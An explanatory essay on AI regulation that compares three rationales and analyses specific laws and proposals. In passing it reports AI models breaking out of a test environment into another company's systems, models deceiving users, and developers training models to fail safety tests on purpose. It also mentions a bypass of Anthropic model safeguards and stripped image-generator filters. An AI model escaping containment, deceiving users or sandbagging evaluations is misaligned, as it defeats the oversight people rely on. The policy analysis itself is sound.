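# Three rationales for regulating AI (mass destruction, societal disruption and existential risk) and the legal provisions each supports

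## The three arguments and the parts of a legal provision

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation covers how companies build AI systems and how people use them. The European Union has a general AI Act, China has rules for particular kinds of AI service, and three US states have passed statutes on safety frameworks for the most advanced models, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group ARI. Lawmakers who want such rules tend to give one of three reasons. AI could help people kill on a large scale, it could disrupt society through ordinary use, or it could escape human control and end humanity or permanently cripple it. A technology investor listed the reasons in this form in an essay for the newsletter Weighty Thoughts, written after the UK's AI summit of November 2023. The investor thinks all three miss what is new about AI.

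### The three rationales

The mass-destruction rationale is that governments must regulate AI because it could help people carry out attacks with mass casualties or comparable damage. The usual example is a person with no training in biology who wants to grow and release a dangerous pathogen, and who gets laboratory advice from a chatbot that once only an expert could have given. Similar fears apply to attacks on computer networks and to the other chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such weapons. Failing to rule out this danger is much weaker than showing that it exists.

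The societal-disruption rationale is that governments must regulate AI because its ordinary use could cause widespread job loss, discrimination, deception or other social harm, even if nobody intends it. In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell describe hypothetical software that predicts, from public data, whether a person will be arrested in the next year. Employers find it convenient and use it to screen applicants. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same software and arrest more of the unemployed. These arrests become new data, which makes the predictions worse for the same people.

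The existential-risk rationale is that governments must regulate AI because it could cause human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over the future. In the best-known version, a single very capable system pursues a goal its makers did not intend and resists correction. Critch and Russell describe a slower version, in which companies automate their management because automated rivals undercut them, and the automated firms come to trade mostly with one another. These firms eventually use up farmland and drinking water, and by then people depend on them too heavily to switch them off. Losses of control far short of extinction have already happened. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that in July 2026, during an in-house cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the company's models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face,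 a company that hosts AI models.

The three arguments overlap. The story of the automated companies, for example, begins with managers losing their jobs, which is societal disruption, and ends with humanity's survival in doubt, which is existential risk.

Other writers categorize the risks differently. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a June 2026 Financial Times column republished in The Irish Times, also has three categories: a collapse in fundamental human values, some huge specific dangers, and widespread disruption. The "specific dangers" (crippling cyberattacks, lethal pathogens) roughly match the mass-destruction rationale, and disruption appears in both lists. But the columnist's main worry, that people will stop thinking for themselves and nobody will answer for what machines decide, doesn't clearly fit any of the three rationales. Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how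 they arise, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their "malfunctions" category includes both a chatbot's false medical advice and a total loss of control, which a list sorted by severity would separate. *TASRA* sorts risks into six types by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they intended it.

The threefold list of rationales is no more correct than the others, but it is useful here because it matches the justifications lawmakers give for their bills in speeches and preambles. This makes it possible to check whether each bill's contents fit its justification.

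### The ordinary grounds for regulation

The three rationales for regulating AI look less unusual beside the grounds on which governments have long regulated dangerous and unfair products. *From Ethics to Law* (Chesterman, 2023) gives two grounds that come from the economics of markets. Sellers often know much more about a product than buyers do, and a sale can harm third parties who had no say in it (an externality). A third ground is social policy and the defence of rights, which can justify a rule even when it costs money. Racial discrimination, for example, is unlawful whether or not it would be efficient. But a rule can also slow innovation, burden firms for no benefit or distort a market, so a government may reasonably decide not to regulate a sector.

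All three grounds support the societal-disruption rationale. An employer who buys screening software cannot see how it errs, the rejected applicant is a third party to the sale, and equal treatment is a settled social policy. In many places existing law already forbids the harm, and the open question is whether AI requires further rules. The mass-destruction rationale rests almost entirely on harm to third parties, since the victims of an attack had no part in any sale. The existential-risk rationale does too, but there the third party is everyone, and no court would be left to award damages. Rules that compensate victims afterward are therefore of little use against extinction, and of limited use against an attack whose damages would exceed what any company could pay.

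Both arguments therefore tend to favour acting early, when there is the least evidence. Chesterman explains the problem using David Collingridge's 1980 idea that a new technology is easy to control before its harms are known but hard to control afterwards. In 1906, for example, dust was the main concern of a British Royal Commission that examined the risks of motor cars.

One response is the precautionary principle, which supports acting against a serious harm before science has settled how likely it is. Chesterman thinks people invoke it too freely about AI. The harm from a self-driving car is well understood and can be weighed against the harm from human drivers. Chesterman considers the principle appropriate only for the possibility of a general AI turning on its makers, where both the nature and the probability of the risk are uncertain. On this view, a true existential threat could justify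 a ban on research, like those on biological and chemical weapons, though no major jurisdiction had imposed such a ban when Chesterman wrote.

### What a provision consists of

A rationale is a reason to have some law. It does not settle what the law should contain. For that one has to look at single provisions, and a provision has four parts:

- the trigger, the fact that brings a system, company or use under the rule;
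- the duty, what the rule requires or forbids;
- the addressee, the person or organisation that must comply;
- the means of enforcement, what happens to an addressee who does not.

The scheme adapts one from *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), in which the legal scholar Cary Coglianese divides every regulation into regulator, target, command and consequences. Coglianese also explains that the trigger deserves separate treatment because moving it can change how much freedom the addressee has, even when the addressee and the goal stay the same. If a rule limits the pollution from any one smokestack, the factory's owner must comply, but the trigger is the smokestack. If the rule instead limits the factory's average emissions, the same owner must comply but can let one smokestack pollute more if another pollutes less.

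Duties also come in several kinds. A regulator can order a particular precaution, such as installing a ventilation system. It can set a required result, such as keeping contaminants below a certain level, and let the firm choose the method. It can also demand information, or require a firm to write its own safety plan and follow it. Requiring a plan gives the firm the most discretion, and regulators tend to need this approach where they know less than the firm does.

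The federal explosives law, in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, is a simple example. It prohibits anyone from engaging in the business of importing, manufacturing or dealing in explosive materials without a licence. The trigger is engaging in that business, the duty is to hold a licence, and the addressee is any person who runs such a business. To enforce the duty, a court can impose a fine, up to ten years in prison, or both.

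Other provisions in the same chapter have their own triggers. A licensed dealer who sells explosives must record the buyer's identity and intended use. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Penalty Provisions For Section 842 Offenses*, a person who learns that explosives are missing from stock must report the theft or loss within 24 hours, and failing to do so is a lesser offence punishable by up to one year in prison.

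Congress stated that the purpose of the 1970 Act was to reduce the hazard from misuse and from unsafe or insecure storage of explosives, without undue burdens on mining, farming and other lawful work. The triggers fit that purpose well because they apply to the trade in explosives, long before anyone uses them, and don't affect the great majority of businesses, which never handle explosives. Congress could write these triggers because explosives are physical goods that pass through identifiable hands, and because everyone already agreed on which materials explode. Both conditions are absent or weaker for AI.

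### Models, weights and training compute

Some technical terms are needed to explain what an AI trigger can attach to. Most current AI models are neural networks, programs made of layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight, and together the weights determine what the model produces from a given input. In a training run, computers show the network enormous numbers of examples, and an algorithm, rather than an engineer, adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Further training shapes the model for particular tasks or for better behaviour.

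A model's finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft as they would if someone stole dynamite.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. American bills often set their threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second without pause would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach it. A hundred thousand such chips, working perfectly, would need about twelve days. Nobody reaches this threshold by accident or in a small facility, which is much of the appeal of compute as a trigger. However, the count excludes the computation a model later uses to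 answer questions.

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. The models behind general chatbots are foundation models, but a program that only analyzes X-rays is not. The law uses several names for the most advanced foundation models. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the 2023 US executive order on AI used "dual-use foundation models", while the EU AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". In US statutes and bills, a "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Elsewhere the phrase means one of the most capable models of its time, and the two definitions will cover increasingly different sets of models as computing gets cheaper.

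### Rules for models, developers and uses

AI provisions differ most in what triggers them. The three main triggers are the model, the use and the developer, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an example of each.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used properties of the model as its trigger. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and legislators later added a training cost of at least $100 million. The addressee was the developer, as in the smokestack case. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued for damages.

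Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have regulated AI according to how it was used. It would have covered AI systems that made decisions with a material effect on a person's access to work, banking, insurance, healthcare and the like. Developers, distributors and business users would all have had to write risk plans and impact assessments, however small or simple the model.

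Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a rule aimed at developers apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion in a year on research and development of general AI, regardless of the size of any one model. They compare this with banking, where many duties depend on the size of the institution.

Supporters of use rules want to leave developers free to experiment, while supporters of model rules would rather burden a few developers than millions of users. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider both approaches inadequate. Use rules fall short because users can hardly detect whether a model has learned in training to deceive people, and they may be the ones it deceives. The Texas definition of a "decision" was also so wide that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have owed an impact assessment, since the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Model rules do not cover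 a developer that lets a foreign government steal its most valuable algorithm, because carelessness with secrets is not a property of any model.

These are good objections, and the case for regulating large developers is strong where the danger comes from how a company behaves. But a billion-dollar trigger would miss small firms that use distillation, which means training a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, so a small firm could acquire some of a leading model's abilities while staying far below the trigger. How much that matters depends on the rationale. Someone who fears a homemade pathogen should worry about cheap copies of last year's best model. The copies matter less to someone who fears that the most capable systems will escape control, since distillation alone cannot make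 a model more capable than the one it imitates.

The other triggers depend on the rationale in the same way. Toner and Fist point out in *Regulating the AI Frontier* that discrimination, disinformation and job loss do not come mainly from the most advanced systems, so rules for those systems would do little about such harms. A compute threshold, for example, would miss the employers' screening software. A rule on hiring would have done nothing about the OpenAI models that broke out during an internal test, before any employer could misuse them. So for each rationale, supposing it is right, what fact should bring a company under the law, and what should the company then have to do?

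## The mass-destruction argument and provisions modelled on weapons control

The mass-destruction argument starts from the observation that quite a few people have wanted to kill large numbers of strangers, but hardly any have known how. On this view, the difficulty of such attacks has protected the public at least as well as the police have. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet failed in its attempts to make biological weapons. It did make the nerve gas sarin, which it used to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

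The next step in the argument is that AI supplies skill cheaply. Human experts take years to train and may refuse a request or report it, whereas a user who gets past a chatbot's safeguards needs only an inexpensive subscription. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe how two researchers in 2021 altered MegaSyn, a program they had built from public data and software to propose molecules for new drugs. MegaSyn normally penalises toxicity. The researchers reversed that setting, ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook and got more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some with a predicted lethality above that of the nerve agent VX.

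To turn a list of molecules into a weapon, somebody has to obtain the ingredients, make the compound and spread it, and MegaSyn helps with none of that. The mass-destruction argument depends heavily on whether chatbots help novices with this practical work. Researchers try to settle that question with uplift studies, which are experiments on how much AI adds to what a person could already do.

The argument's next step is that even one successful attack would be intolerable. Governments tolerate a certain amount of most crimes. In the US, for example, a cardholder can dispute fraudulent charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security, and everyone puts up with the fraud that remains. An engineered pandemic would do too much harm to be tolerated even occasionally. The argument also holds that punishment comes too late, because it cannot undo the deaths and an attacker who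 expects to die has no reason to fear prison.

If this argument is right, the law has to act before an attack. Since nobody can pick out the rare attacker among millions of ordinary users in advance, it has to limit access to the means. In 2024 four US senators proposed oversight of the most advanced models on these grounds. One of them, Mitt Romney, spoke of misuse by both "foreign adversaries and bad actors" (Office of Senator Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). A rule that hinders one of these groups may do nothing about the other, because a lone attacker needs only a chatbot account, while a foreign government can train its own model.

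### When limits on access are worth their cost

Any limit on access to a technology also keeps it from people who would have used it well. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires the capability, the misuse causes harm, and the authorities respond. Societies mostly intervene at the later links because more is known by then. A question about how to break into a network could come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff, and the company running the chatbot often can't tell which.

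To compare interventions, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios. The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio measures how much harder the intervention hits misuse than use. Written out, they are:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (effect on the misuses caught ÷ effect on the uses caught)

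If the product is above 1, the intervention prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one virology question in ten million comes from a would-be attacker, that an honest answer is worth $1 on average, and that answering the attacker does an expected $1 million of harm (a one-in-100,000 chance of contributing to a $100 billion disaster). The Value Ratio is then about 0.1. A ban on all virology questions treats everyone alike, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1, the product of the two ratios is 0.1, and the ban costs ten times what it saves. Now suppose a filter blocks 90% of the attackers' questions and 1% of the honest ones. Its Targetedness Ratio is 90 and the product is 9, so the filter saves nine times what it costs. But if attackers can usually rephrase a blocked question, so that blocking it prevents only a tenth of the harm, the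 product falls to 0.9 and the filter costs slightly more than it saves.

Nobody knows the real numbers. The chance of disaster is the least certain, and someone who assumes it is a hundred times larger can justify the ban. The formula is most useful for comparing two rules that address the same danger, because the unknown harm is then the same for both.

Anderljung and Hazell consider limits on capabilities more likely to be justified where later interventions don't work well enough, where the harm is very large, or where the limit barely affects honest users. Nuclear weapons are their example of the first condition, because defence against a nuclear strike is difficult and retaliation risks escalation. Governments therefore try to stop the weapons from spreading. Chemical weapons are similar, so international rules also restrict their precursor chemicals. For AI, they suggest letting people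 use a risky model only through the developer's own servers, where the developer can filter the output, keep logs and approve exceptions for researchers who work on antidotes. People who had their own copy of an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

### Controls on DNA, computing power and models

Weapons control usually relies on checking buyers and licensing exports. Four American measures apply these methods to AI or to other things an attacker would need.

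| Provision | Trigger | Duty | Addressee | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-order screening (2024 White House framework) | Buying synthetic DNA with federal research money | Use only suppliers that screen orders and customers | The funded institution | Loss of federal funding | Under revision since a May 2025 presidential order |
| Identity checks on cloud customers (2024 proposed rule) | A foreign customer opens an account | Verify the customer's identity and report certain large AI training runs | US cloud companies | Civil and criminal penalties | Still only a proposal in January 2025 |
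| Export controls on chips (since October 2022) | Sending a chip above set performance limits to China | Obtain a licence | The exporter | Fines and prison | In force, with many amendments |
| Licence demand on Anthropic (June 2026) | Exporting the Mythos or Fable models, or giving foreigners access | Obtain a licence | Anthropic | Fines and prison | Lifted after 18 days |

DNA screening is possible because biologists now order genes from companies, which make and ship the DNA from a sequence the laboratory sends. A company that screens compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and has a person look at any match. This does well on the Targetedness Ratio, since few honest customers order genes from dangerous viruses and most of those who do work at institutions the company can verify. It also works whether the customer learned the biology from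 a chatbot or from a textbook. But the 2024 framework applied only to buyers with federal money, and as of 2025 no federal statute required suppliers to screen. Anderljung and Hazell favour a similar duty on companies that make chemicals to order, and think such measures probably matter more than restrictions on the AI models.

Checks on cloud customers come from banking, where the practice is called "know your customer". Someone who wants to train a large model, or run a stolen one for many users, can rent chips from a cloud company instead of buying them. Many cloud companies probably already check their customers against the Entity List, a US government list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. The proposed rule would have gone further by requiring identity checks on all foreign customers. It would have done little to stop an American attacker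 or a novice using a chatbot, who doesn't rent a data centre.

Chip controls target states. The US government introduced them to stop what it regarded as Chinese misuse of AI, including domestic surveillance and human rights abuses. Anderljung and Hazell see the same reasoning in nuclear non-proliferation: the US can't intervene once a Chinese agency has a working system, so it restricts the chips beforehand. Of the provisions in the table, chip controls are the most firmly established and the least related to the threat politicians usually cite, a homemade pathogen.

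The demand on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further than any of these because it restricted a model directly. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Jordan Mills, 2026) describes it as the first use of US export controls on model weights. Someone had reported a way around the safeguards on Mythos and Fable that could have let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the department can use to tell an individual company that a particular export needs a licence. The letter covered access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those working for Anthropic in the United States.

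Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. On 26 June the department allowed about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

This gives some support to weapons-style control, since the government acted within weeks, before any known disaster, and backed down once it was satisfied with the safeguards. But the letter only worked because the weights were on computers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published them, it could not have cut off access. The restriction was also badly targeted by the formula above, since every honest user worldwide lost access because of a flaw that few would have exploited. And a letter to one company gives its competitors little idea of what would bring them under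 the same restriction.

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June 2026, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which ruled out compulsory licensing and created a voluntary procedure for models with advanced hacking abilities. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain the steps in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests (a benchmark) that measures how well a model can carry out or prevent cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. After that, the model goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together, before any broad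 release.

Of the four parts of a provision, the order has a trigger and an addressee but no duty or penalty. It expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Levi and colleagues point out that a company that does not join may still find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner, so companies are under pressure to join.

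The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares this treatment of models with the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty countries coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers and sensors. It also notes that a major developer could decline to take part, that the criteria could be too narrow, and that 30 days could be too short to find the risks. Because federal computers would hold sensitive details about the models, the computers would also be a target for spies.

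Under the mass-destruction rationale, a larger gap is that the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help a beginner grow a virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered. In September 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would close this gap and make review compulsory. Jordan Mills reports that developers would have to give the NSA full access to a model before release, so that the agency could test how useful the model would be for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

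The administration has also kept the procedure secret. It outlined the framework to a handful of technology companies, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026), and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported on 6 October that it was still unpublished. Anderljung and Hazell note that speed cameras are much less effective when drivers know where they are, and a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to fail them on purpose. These are good reasons to hide the questions, but they don't seem to justify hiding who reviews a model, for how long, and what happens if the review goes badly.

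### A hazard scale for models

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wants a procedure closer to the regulation of nuclear plants and laboratories. On 17 November 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, he published *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short policy document based on the principle that more dangerous technology needs tighter controls. It contains no bill text. Its main proposal is a common scale of hazard levels for AI models, with required safeguards at each level. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale within six months and test it against real incidents. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, the last of which belongs to the existential-risk rationale.

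Kelly takes the idea from two existing scales. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories, largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far an accident could spread it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels from 1, for work with microbes that don't make healthy people ill, to 4, for work with viruses such as Ebola, where staff may wear sealed suits.

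Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and would check safeguards during development. Kelly compares them with bank and nuclear-plant inspectors, and with the Pentagon staff who watch weapons being built in contractors' factories. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. The plan would also require contractors that provide AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions to assess and disclose known risks. These contractors could face civil liability if they concealed serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings.

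Kelly's proposal addresses the mass-destruction argument much more fully than the executive order does, but it lacks some of what a legal provision needs. It doesn't define "the most advanced AI models", so it is unclear which models it would cover. Its penalties appear only in the part on defence AI, so a company that sold a chatbot to the public and ignored its examiners would apparently face no stated consequence.

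The scale may be harder to write than the nuclear one because a model's hazard has to be inferred from tests, whereas an inspector can weigh plutonium and physicists can calculate what a given quantity would do. Anderljung and Hazell warn that these tests can miss uses nobody thought of. The biosafety levels are a better precedent, since biologists also had to begin with uncertain dangers. Chesterman (*Weapons of Mass Disruption*, 2021) recalls that the scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss gene-splicing agreed to match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, and to put off some experiments. Many countries soon wrote those guidelines into law or funding rules. Chesterman says this is difficult to repeat with AI because its developers are commercial rivals, whereas almost all those biologists worked at public institutions and trusted one another to keep to a moratorium.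 This seems a good reason to favour Kelly's examiners, who would not have to rely on trust.

### The Senate talks on biological and nuclear threats

In the autumn of 2026, a separate group of senators negotiated a bill that could stop a model's release. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Cruz wrote that they were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays the terms that Senate aides and others close to the talks gave Reuters in September, when no text was public.

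The bill would cover models with the most advanced capabilities, which in practice meant those from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers would owe a "duty of care", which would require them to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers had taken reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

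The duty of care and the power to block a release come from different legal traditions. A duty of care is familiar from negligence law, where a court usually decides after an injury whether the defendant was careful enough. Under the mass-destruction argument, that remedy comes too late, although the duty would be more useful if a secretary could demand proof in advance. The power to block a release is much closer to weapons control and, if the argument is right, matters more than the duty of care.

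*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 16 September the chance of a law before the November elections had almost gone. In early December the main proposals came from other members of Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious ones: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Maloy had already proposed another AI bill, the Atomic Act, in August (KSL, *Can we keep AI from risking national security?*, 2026).

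Schiff's bill would go furthest, because it would require approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the voluntary procedure under Executive Order 14409 has become something like a licence in practice, with no statute limiting how officials use it.

### How far the comparison with weapons holds

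Kelly again compared AI with nuclear weapons on 25 November, after reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their strongest models were unsafe to release. Kelly said the country had built protections against nuclear weapons, "so why are we waiting with AI?" (Madison Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

One answer is that nuclear control depends on materials that have no equivalent among AI models. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large, expensive plants to produce, emit detectable radiation and have few lawful buyers. By contrast, anyone with a model's weights can send a copy abroad in minutes, and a model that helps an attacker also helps millions of people write letters and debug software. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, the Value Ratio is enormous for weapons-grade plutonium but may be far below 1 for a general chatbot. A near-total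 ban on such plutonium can therefore make sense even if a similar ban on chatbots would be a bad idea.

The history of nuclear control supports this objection more than Kelly's comparison suggests. Chesterman recounts that Enrico Fermi, who led the team that built the first reactor, thought it hopeless to try to stop the basic knowledge from spreading. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that an international body own everything from the raw materials to the power plants, but the Soviet Union refused. The arrangement that eventually succeeded, under the International Atomic Energy Agency, let countries share the peaceful benefits if they accepted checks that they weren't building bombs. Those checks rely heavily on accounting for nuclear material, whereas model weights spread much more like the knowledge Fermi had in mind than like uranium.

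Chesterman nevertheless thinks the comparison is worth making, partly because nuclear technology has also done a great deal of good in medicine, agriculture and power generation. But a government cannot inspect every computer that holds a copy of a model the way it can inspect a few hundred power reactors.

Defenders of weapons-style rules can reply that AI also has physical points of control, and that the law should concentrate on those. Few companies can make the chips that train leading models, and an exporter has to ship them. An attacker who wants a pathogen has to obtain biological material, however good the AI's advice is. Controlling chips and DNA would then restrict AI-enabled attacks as controlling uranium restricts nuclear weapons, and attackers would still be unable to carry out the attack even if model weights spread.

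This is a good reply for pathogens, with some exceptions. An attacker can split an order among several suppliers, buy a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory, or start from a natural pathogen, which requires no order. But these routes take extra skill, and the argument started from the premise that such skill is scarce. As Anderljung and Hazell say of chemical weapons, reducing the number of people able to cause harm is worthwhile even if some get around the rules.

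Chips are a weaker point of control. Restricting them can slow a government that wants to train its own leading model, but it does little to limit the use of existing models, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. The MegaSyn researchers needed only an old laptop.

The reply hardly works for cyberattacks, because the attacker doesn't need to order anything from a laboratory and can do the damage from a rented server. That leaves access to the model as the main thing to restrict, which helps explain why both the Anthropic letter and Executive Order 14409 were about hacking. Yet the case for acting only beforehand is also weakest for hacking. Anderljung and Hazell observe that defenders can use the same AI abilities to find and repair flaws, and the executive order includes a clearinghouse to coordinate those repairs. Small hospitals and local utilities may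 be slow to install them, so early access for defenders is valuable. But this makes a 30-day delay while they catch up much easier to justify than permanent control like that applied to plutonium.

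## The societal-disruption argument and rules on how AI is used

The societal-disruption argument is mostly about employers, banks, landlords and software companies going about their ordinary business, whereas the mass-destruction argument is about rare people who intend harm. People who make the societal-disruption argument think the harm has already begun, so they don't need to predict a disaster. In a 2024 law-review article, Noam Kolt lists racially biased software for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, and medical chatbots that promoted self-harm.

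Each harm is often small, which makes it harder to put right. Suppose a hypothetical screening program wrongly lowers 10,000 applicants' chances of a job by one percentage point, and the job is worth $5,000 more to each of them than their next best option. Together they lose $500,000, but each loses only $50 on average, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Kolt argues that AI developers have little incentive to install adequate safeguards because they don't bear the cost of harms spread across society.

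An applicant who wanted to sue would struggle to prove discrimination. Suppose the program passes 12% of the men who apply and 9% of the women. US agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's as evidence of discrimination, and the women's rate here is only three-quarters of the men's. But a rejected woman can't see either rate, and the employer may never have calculated them.

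If this is right, lawsuits alone will correct few of these harms. The law has to require anyone who uses AI for important decisions to check what it does and tell the people it affects.

### Four harms that need different rules

"Societal disruption" covers at least four problems (discrimination, deception, harm to children and job loss), and a rule that works for one can be useless for another.

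Discrimination happens in decisions about people, so a rule can require tests for bias before a decision, or an explanation and an appeal after it. Labels often prevent people from being deceived, for example into believing that a faked video is real or that a chatbot is human. But a label doesn't help a woman whose colleagues share a fake nude picture of her, since the picture humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake. Legislators have turned to bans for that kind of deepfake (a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of a real person).

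Labels also do little for children, who may know that a chatbot is a machine and still grow dependent on it. Rules to protect them tend to restrict what companies may offer minors. It isn't obvious what a rule on job loss should forbid, because the AI may be working as intended, without anyone lying to the dismissed worker or treating one group worse than another.

### Why the trigger is a use

Rules of this kind usually apply to uses of AI because the same model can be harmless in one use and harmful in another. A model that sorts documents by topic raises little concern in a library, but an employer who uses it to sort job applicants may be breaking the law.

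The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* proposes more generally that governments regulate the "AI system", meaning the program together with the institution that uses it. One of its examples is a program that predicts which applicants will succeed as teachers. If the designers set it to avoid hiring bad teachers, it will also reject more people who would have been good ones. The essay regards choices between such errors as policy, and argues that regulators should ask how a system distributes resources and respect before they ask whether it violates anyone's rights.

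This argument is persuasive in the teachers' case. Although no candidate has a right to the job, the public has an interest in who bears the errors, and measuring the model could not settle that question. But a rule triggered by use can cover a vast number of small businesses, so legislators must specify which uses count, and the definitions get long.

### The EU's banned practices and high-risk uses

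The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright, puts heavy duties on a longer list of "high-risk" uses, requires disclosure for some others and leaves most alone. (Its rules on models with systemic risk are separate and use a compute threshold.) The original bans, in Article 5, cover:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm;
- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated or disproportionate ways;
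- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits;
- collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database;
- inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons;
- inferring race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data;
- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for abducted people.

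A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The police in Critch and Russell's story, who arrest people on the advice of a prediction program, would probably break the third ban if the program relied only on profiles. The ban exempts software that helps an officer assess objective facts linked to a crime.

High-risk uses are lawful but subject to conditions. Annex III of the Act lists them in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. Annex I adds AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

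The Act divides the duties between the "provider", who develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the "deployer", who uses it at work. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A deployer must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, watch for problems and keep the logs. It must tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about them. Deployers that are public bodies, or companies that score credit or price life and health insurance, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

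Most of these rules are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, changed several dates.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
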